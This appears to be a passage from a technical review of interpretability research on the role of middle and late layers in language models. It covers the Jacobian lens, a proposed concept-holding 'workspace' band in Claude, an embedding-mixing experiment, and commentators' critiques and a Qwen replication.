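Late layers sometimes change an answer, though it isn't clear how often. *The Shape of Wisdom* summarises research suggesting that in multiple-choice questions, attention in a few middle layers selects the answer letter and a small number of heads then raise its probability. In that case, the late layers strengthen an existing choice. The same summary describes incorrect worked examples in the prompt overriding a correct internal answer at a critical layer.

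*Wrong Before Right* (2026) argues that late layers can also correct errors made by the middle layers. If so, weakening the late layers should bring back the wrong answer, mainly on questions where the middle layers favoured it. The paper reports this effect on pairs of closely matched prompts and calls it causal. But in a test with 96 pairs of more natural questions, the figures were 50% and 36%, a difference that could easily be chance ($p = 0.24$).

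*Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) seems to suggest the opposite. In a model that answers questions about sound, 58.9% of the 73 wrong answers had formed within the first 20% of the layers, and 84.9% before the output layer. The study concludes that wrong answers typically form early and do not change in later layers.

A sample of wrong final answers can't show how often late layers correct errors, because it leaves out every answer they corrected. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. Its answer is right at both the middle layer and the final layer on 80 questions, and wrong at both on 7. The late layers correct 10 answers and make 3 right answers wrong. Of the 10 final errors, 70% were already wrong at the middle layer, even though the late layers fixed 10 of the 17 errors present there. Measuring revision requires comparing the middle and final answers on every question.

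### Confidence, language and format

Late layers may also affect the confidence a model expresses. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), training a model to state its confidence turned most of its errors into low-confidence ones. The hidden states for the stated confidence also became more clearly ordered from low to high. The paper suggests that the model already had a signal of its uncertainty and that training improved a late step that turns this signal into words. The observations fit this explanation but show only that the late states changed. A direct test would be to replace the signal in an earlier layer and check whether the stated confidence changes.

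Evidence for language selection in late layers is mostly correlational. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes research in which similarity between languages rose until about three quarters of the depth and then fell. This is consistent with late layers producing words in a particular language, but the patching experiment by Dumas and colleagues suggests that language selection can happen much earlier.

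The last layer seems especially important for the form of the answer. In the audio study's test of skipping one layer at a time on a single example, the model failed to give a valid answer only when the last of its 48 layers was skipped. The answer's concept still appeared internally whichever layer was missing. *Wrong Before Right* similarly distinguishes failing to correct an internal error from failing to connect an answer to the right option letter.

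A wrong output may be due to the middle layers rather than the late ones. When *Represented but misread* put the fine-tuned model's hidden states for a statement into the original OLMo 2, the original model's truth-judgement score rose from 0.63 to 1.51, although its late layers were unchanged. Those layers could make better use of the statement once the middle of the network represented it differently.

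## Is there a middle band that holds concepts and not the next word?

The logit lens and the tuned lens both read a hidden state as a prediction of the next token. A state may also hold concepts that the model will use later or never put into words, and neither lens finds those well. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) built a different lens to find them and applied it to Claude, their employer Anthropic's family of models. They argue that a band of layers covering a little over half of the network holds concepts that the model can reason with and report, and that the last few layers switch to predicting the next word.

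### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens estimates which words a hidden state makes more likely, either immediately or later in the text. Suppose we nudge the hidden state at position $t$ after layer $l$. The nudge changes the final hidden state at $t$ and, through attention, the final states at later positions $t'$. For a very small nudge these changes are proportional to it, and a matrix of derivatives, called the Jacobian, describes them. Gurnee and colleagues average this matrix over positions and over 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens:

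$$J_l = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\; t' \geq t,\; \text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\right]$$

This gives one matrix per layer. To read a state, one multiplies it by the matrix for its layer and then applies the model's own normalisation and unembedding:

$$\text{lens}(h_l) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U \, \text{LN}(J_l h_l)\big)$$

The result is a ranked list of tokens. Each token's lens vector at layer $l$ is its row of $W_U J_l$. Moving a state along that vector raises the token's score, on average over many texts.

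The Jacobian for a single text combines a state's general effect on what the model is likely to output with effects specific to that text. Averaging over unrelated texts keeps mostly the general effect.

Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, gives an example in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a set of responses that Anthropic invited. In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model seems to retrieve "basketball" at the token "Jordan", even though "basketball" is very unlikely to be the next word. The Jacobian lens can show "basketball" there because states with a "basketball" component often make that word more likely a few words later.

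The logit lens is the special case of the Jacobian lens in which $J_l$ is the identity matrix. The tuned lens is trained to match the final output, so it can skip the intermediate steps. On one question with the answer "red", the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive depths, while the tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 onwards. The Jacobian lens also found more of the known intermediate concepts than the other two lenses on all six sets of test prompts. It was the worst of the three at predicting the next token, but its purpose is to find other content.

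### What the layer numbers mean

The proposed band runs from about 38% to 92% of the model's depth. Gurnee and colleagues took 25 evenly spaced layers and renumbered them from 0 to 100, so their "layer 38" is 38% of the way through the model. Unless they say otherwise, the model is Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The samples are about 4.2 points apart. The one before 38 is at 33, so a change that first appears at 38 could have happened anywhere between the two. If the model had 96 layers, the samples would be four layers apart, and a change spread over four layers could look like a single step. Only two samples come after layer 92, too few to show how abruptly the band ends.

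Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that sampling makes the boundaries look sharper than they are. They also report that the transition is more gradual in some models, and that the blocks sometimes contain smaller blocks.

### Three blocks and four statistics

The layer comparison applies CKA to the lens vectors, so its items are vocabulary tokens, not texts. The resulting similarity matrix has an early block covering about the first third of the network, a long middle block and a small late block.

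A massive activation would directly affect a similarity matrix computed from hidden states, but it doesn't directly affect this one. The residual stream still makes neighbouring layers alike, though, because $J_l$ and $J_{l+1}$ are nearly the same matrix if the layer between them adds only a small update. The blocks also reflect how the rest of the network turns a state into words, not what the states contain. Gurnee and colleagues infer the middle block's role by elimination. The first layer's state identifies little more than the current token, and the last layer's state has to predict the next one, so intermediate concepts would have to be in between.

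Four statistics provide more direct evidence:

| Statistic | What it measures | Before layer 38 | Layers 38–92 | After layer 92 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token accuracy | How often the lens's top few tokens include the model's own prediction | Near zero in most layers | Rises slowly | Jumps |
| Excess kurtosis | How far a few tokens stand out from all the others | Near zero | High | Falls |
| Persistence | How often the top token is the same at nearby positions, compared with shuffled positions | Near chance | High | Falls towards chance |
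| Effective dimension | Share of the state's dimensions needed to capture most of the variation among lens vectors | Small | Much larger | Rises a little further |

Excess kurtosis is zero when the token scores follow a bell curve, as random noise would. It would be about 15 if ten tokens out of 100,000 scored 20 standard deviations above the rest. High kurtosis therefore means the lens picks out a few words clearly. High persistence means the same words remain from one position to the next, as expected for a topic or a task but not for a series of next-word predictions.

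The four statistics agree well on where the band starts, but they aren't independent, because they all depend on the same lens. Effective dimension even uses the same vectors as the CKA matrix. If the lens vectors for the early layers lie mostly in a few directions, the lens can't distinguish much in those layers, whatever the states contain. This alone could produce the poor early readouts.

Part of the late rise in the lens's accuracy follows from its definition, because at the end of the network the lens is almost the same as the model's own output step. The definition doesn't require accuracy to rise slowly through the middle layers and then jump within the last few, so that pattern is informative.

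Gurnee and colleagues say that the early layers may contain little that the model could put into words, or may contain it in a form that the lens can't read. The second explanation is plausible because the lens approximates all the remaining layers with one linear map, and more layers remain when it starts near the input. They also call their choice of the late boundary somewhat post hoc and say they have no principled definition that separates a concept the model is using from a word it is preparing to output.

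Comparing the three lenses suggests that the band divides further. From about layer 38 to 58, the Jacobian lens reveals intermediate concepts that the logit lens mostly misses. From about layer 62 to 92, the logit lens reveals many of them too. This may explain why studies that use the logit lens, such as the one by Wendler and colleagues, report readable concepts only from about halfway through the network. In the first third of the network, the tuned lens outperforms the logit lens almost entirely because of a learned constant, so the tuned lens's predictions there barely depend on the text.

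### How separate are the concepts from the next word?

The evidence is clearest when the model writes one thing while working on another. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting that hung "crookedly". At the token "ook", the top word in the lens was "orange" over a range of layers, then changed in the last few layers to "edly", the next piece of the word. When they asked the model to work out $3^2 - 2$ instead, the lens showed "nine" and, at later layers, "seven".

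Reading a word off a state doesn't show that the model uses it, so they also swapped one concept for another. In the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", they replaced the state's component along the lens vector for "spider" with an equal component along the vector for "ant", and the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, Sonnet 4.5 gave the answer that fits the new concept 70% of the time after the swap.

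Exchanging the intermediate concept, the animal, took effect about 17 points of depth earlier than exchanging the answer. This is good evidence that the concept comes first and the answer depends on it. If exchanging the animals worked only because the vector for "spider" already contained some of the vector for "8", the two exchanges should work at the same depths.

The separation is far from complete, though. Gurnee and colleagues note that the next word sometimes appears in the middle band too. When they asked the model to think of a sport and then name it, "Soccer" ranked first in the lens at the end of the band, just before the model said it.

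Another experiment suggests that the early and late parts of the band have different roles. The model read a passage that implied a concept (for example France, implied by croissants and the Louvre) and then had to name either that concept or a different one of the same kind. According to Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who commented on the work, removing the concept's lens vector from the late part made the model less likely to say the word under both instructions. Removing it from the early part barely affected the model's ability to name the concept, but when the model was supposed to name a different one, it said the implied concept about five times as often. They give the early part as layers 9–13 and the late part as layers 18–22. They appear to count the 25 sampled layers from zero, which would put the two parts at about 38–54% and 75–92% of the depth. The late part of the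 "concept" band therefore seems to represent the particular word the model is going to say.

The concepts are also only a small part of the hidden state. At any position, about 25 lens vectors are active above chance, and together they account for less than 10% of the variance. A similarity profile of whole hidden states could therefore fail to show the start of the band, or show an unrelated boundary.

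### Mixing two countries

The best evidence for an abrupt change comes from an experiment whose main measurement doesn't use the lens. Gurnee and colleagues took 16 pairs of country names, each a single token, and 40 ordinary sentences with a gap for the name, such as "My sister has always wanted to visit". In place of the name's embedding they inserted a mixture of the embeddings of the two countries, A and B:

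$$e = (1 - \alpha)\, e_B + \alpha\, e_A$$

They raised the weight $\alpha$ from 0 (pure B) to 1 (pure A) and recorded the hidden state at the position of the name at every sampled layer. Let $x_\alpha$ be the state at one layer for a given weight. They measured how far it lies along the straight line from the pure-B state to the pure-A state:

$$\text{share}(\alpha) = \frac{(x_\alpha - x_0) \cdot (x_1 - x_0)}{\|x_1 - x_0\|^2}$$

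By definition, the share is 0 for pure B and 1 for pure A at every layer, but the path between them can differ. If a layer passes on the mixture, an input with 40% of A gives a share of about 0.4. If the layer settles on one country, the share stays near 0 until $\alpha$ reaches some threshold and then switches to nearly 1.

In the early layers, the share changed smoothly and roughly in proportion to the mixture. From about layer 38, it stayed near one end or the other and switched sharply at a threshold that differed between trials. The switch was about equally sharp in all the later layers. With the most ambiguous mixtures, the middle and late states for the different sentences formed two groups, one near each country, with few in between.

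The lens readouts showed the same pattern. A pure country name appeared in the readout after only a few layers. For the most ambiguous mixtures, neither name ranked highly until about layer 38. The switch became sharp at slightly earlier layers along the two countries' lens vectors alone than in the full state. The early readouts for pure names also show that the lens can read something well before the band begins, even if only the input word.

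### Why this is stronger evidence than a block

As shown earlier, an algorithm will divide a similarity matrix into blocks even if similarity falls evenly with distance between layers. The mixing experiment doesn't need an algorithm to place boundaries. The input changes in small steps, and the state at one layer either changes in proportion or jumps.

The measurement also avoids most of the artefacts that affect similarity profiles. Subtracting $x_0$ removes any component that is the same for every mixture, such as a constant massive activation. The division cancels growth in the length of the stream. Each trial has its own threshold, and the plot aligns the trials at that threshold, so averaging doesn't blur the jump.

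But the experiment shows an abrupt response to the *mixture* at a given layer, not an abrupt change from one *layer* to the next. Suppose every sampled layer shrinks the range of $\alpha$ over which the state switches by 20%. The range would fall from 1 at the embedding to 0.13 at layer 38, where the response would look like a switch even though each sampled layer had shrunk the range by the same proportion. By layer 92, the range would be below 0.01. The switch instead stays about equally sharp after layer 38, which counts against steady shrinking unless the steps in $\alpha$ were too coarse to show the difference.

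It's also unclear what the model determines at that depth. Half of one country's embedding plus half of another's is unlike any real token, so the early layers may just be identifying the word. Busigin and Pinter found that models finish joining the pieces of split words within the first 30% of their layers, a point that here falls not much before layer 38. Recognising a word is probably necessary for reasoning with the concept, but this experiment can't separate the two. Mixtures that keep the word intact and vary its meaning, for example by gradually changing the context of "bank", would be a better test of concepts.

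The share also ignores any movement of the state away from the line between the two countries, so a share near 0 doesn't guarantee that the model treats the input exactly as it would treat pure B. The experiment provides no evidence about the other end of the band, at layer 92.

The finding has some outside support, which Gurnee and colleagues cite. Janiak and colleagues found that as the input changes gradually, middle-layer states stay stable and then shift sharply. Urbina-Rodríguez and colleagues measured how components share information and found a distinct set of middle layers between more redundant early and late ones.

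### What the commentators dispute

The global workspace theory of Dehaene and Naccache predicts that information enters the brain's shared workspace all at once, which they call ignition. In their first draft, they objected that Gurnee and colleagues had shown a band with limited capacity but no all-or-none entry into it. They proposed presenting a stimulus at increasing strengths, such as an image with rising contrast, to check whether the early layers respond gradually while the later representation switches on at a threshold.

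The results of the mixing experiment came after that draft. Dehaene and Naccache accept that the results show a quick transition to one of the two interpretations, but they still list ignition among the properties that need a full demonstration. The experiment differs from what they proposed because it makes two strong candidates compete, whereas a faint image tests whether a single weak one gets in at all. A network could choose sharply between France and China and still represent France only weakly when the input for it is weak.

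Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI systems, question how well the lens captures the representations that matter. The lens has one vector per token, so it may have no vector for "sheepdog" and may have separate vectors for "dog", "Dog" and "DOG". If the model also holds concepts without a single-token name at other depths, the band could begin or end at different layers than the lens suggests.

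Butlin and colleagues raise a related concern about the evidence that lens vectors have unusually wide effects. Gurnee and colleagues found that the next feed-forward network amplifies lens vectors about ten times as strongly as random directions within the band, but hardly more than random directions before it. Butlin and colleagues point out that the lens selects directions for their effect on later output, so they should have large effects inside the network too. This weakens the case for a single shared mechanism. It does less to weaken the case for the band's location, because the same selection applies at every layer and wouldn't by itself explain why the amplification starts near layer 38.

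Gurnee and colleagues partly solved the vocabulary problem with a second lens that covers about 12,700 common words, including words of several tokens. They built it by averaging the states that come just before each word. It showed concepts such as "photosynthesis" where the Jacobian lens showed only "phot". But like the tuned lens, it sometimes showed the answer too early, so it is a poor tool for checking where the band starts.

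### A replication on Qwen

Nanda finds the evidence for intermediate concepts convincing but has doubts about the finer claims, including those about layers. He suspects that some of the results have other explanations or won't carry over to other models. He, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia repeated several experiments on the open-weight Qwen 3.6 27B. Their lens used 25 sequences instead of 1,000. This should be enough for reading concepts, since Gurnee and colleagues found that a lens using only ten sequences gave better results than the older lenses.

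| Experiment | Result in Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| CKA matrix of lens vectors | Similar blocks but less clean, with four or five bands |
| Exchanging the item the model is about to name | Weak effect in the expected direction |
| Holding a concept in mind while copying | Moderate success |
| Concepts shared across languages; misspelled words | Replicated |
| Two-step factual questions | Exchanging the answer always worked better than exchanging the intermediate concept |
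| Planned rhymes; arithmetic | Not replicated |

Using CKA, Nanda sees two or three overlapping bands where Gurnee and colleagues see one long middle block. Nicolini's clustering of hidden states in the same model also gave more than three groups, though lens vectors and hidden states need not change at the same depths. The difference from Claude could be due to the model, the smaller sample of text or the choice of layers to plot. Whatever the cause, it isn't safe to assume that other models have three clean blocks.

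On two-step questions in Claude, the intermediate concept took effect at earlier layers than the answer. This was the main argument that the band holds a step in the reasoning and not a rough version of the next word. Nanda did not find this difference in Qwen. He thinks his questions were too easy and used pairs such as France and Paris, whose representations may differ by little more than a fixed "capital of" direction. That explanation is reasonable but needs testing with harder questions. He also suspects that experimental error or a weaker model caused the failures with rhymes and arithmetic.

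Nanda's group found content in Qwen's middle layers that is clearly not the next word. After the line break in an unexpected line of verse, the lens showed Chinese tokens for "what does this mean", and shortly afterwards "song" or "poem". Steering the model away from those tokens made it less likely to recognise puns and rhymes, although removing them had little effect. Nanda calls these results preliminary.

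Further replications should be fairly easy, because Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) announces a public version of the code and an online demonstration with open-weight models. The mixing experiment would be the most useful one to repeat, and it isn't on Nanda's list. In Qwen, one could record all 64 layers, measure how wide the switch is at each layer, and run the same mixtures through an untrained copy. The case for an abrupt boundary would be much stronger if the width dropped within one or two layers and then stayed constant, and the untrained copy showed nothing similar.
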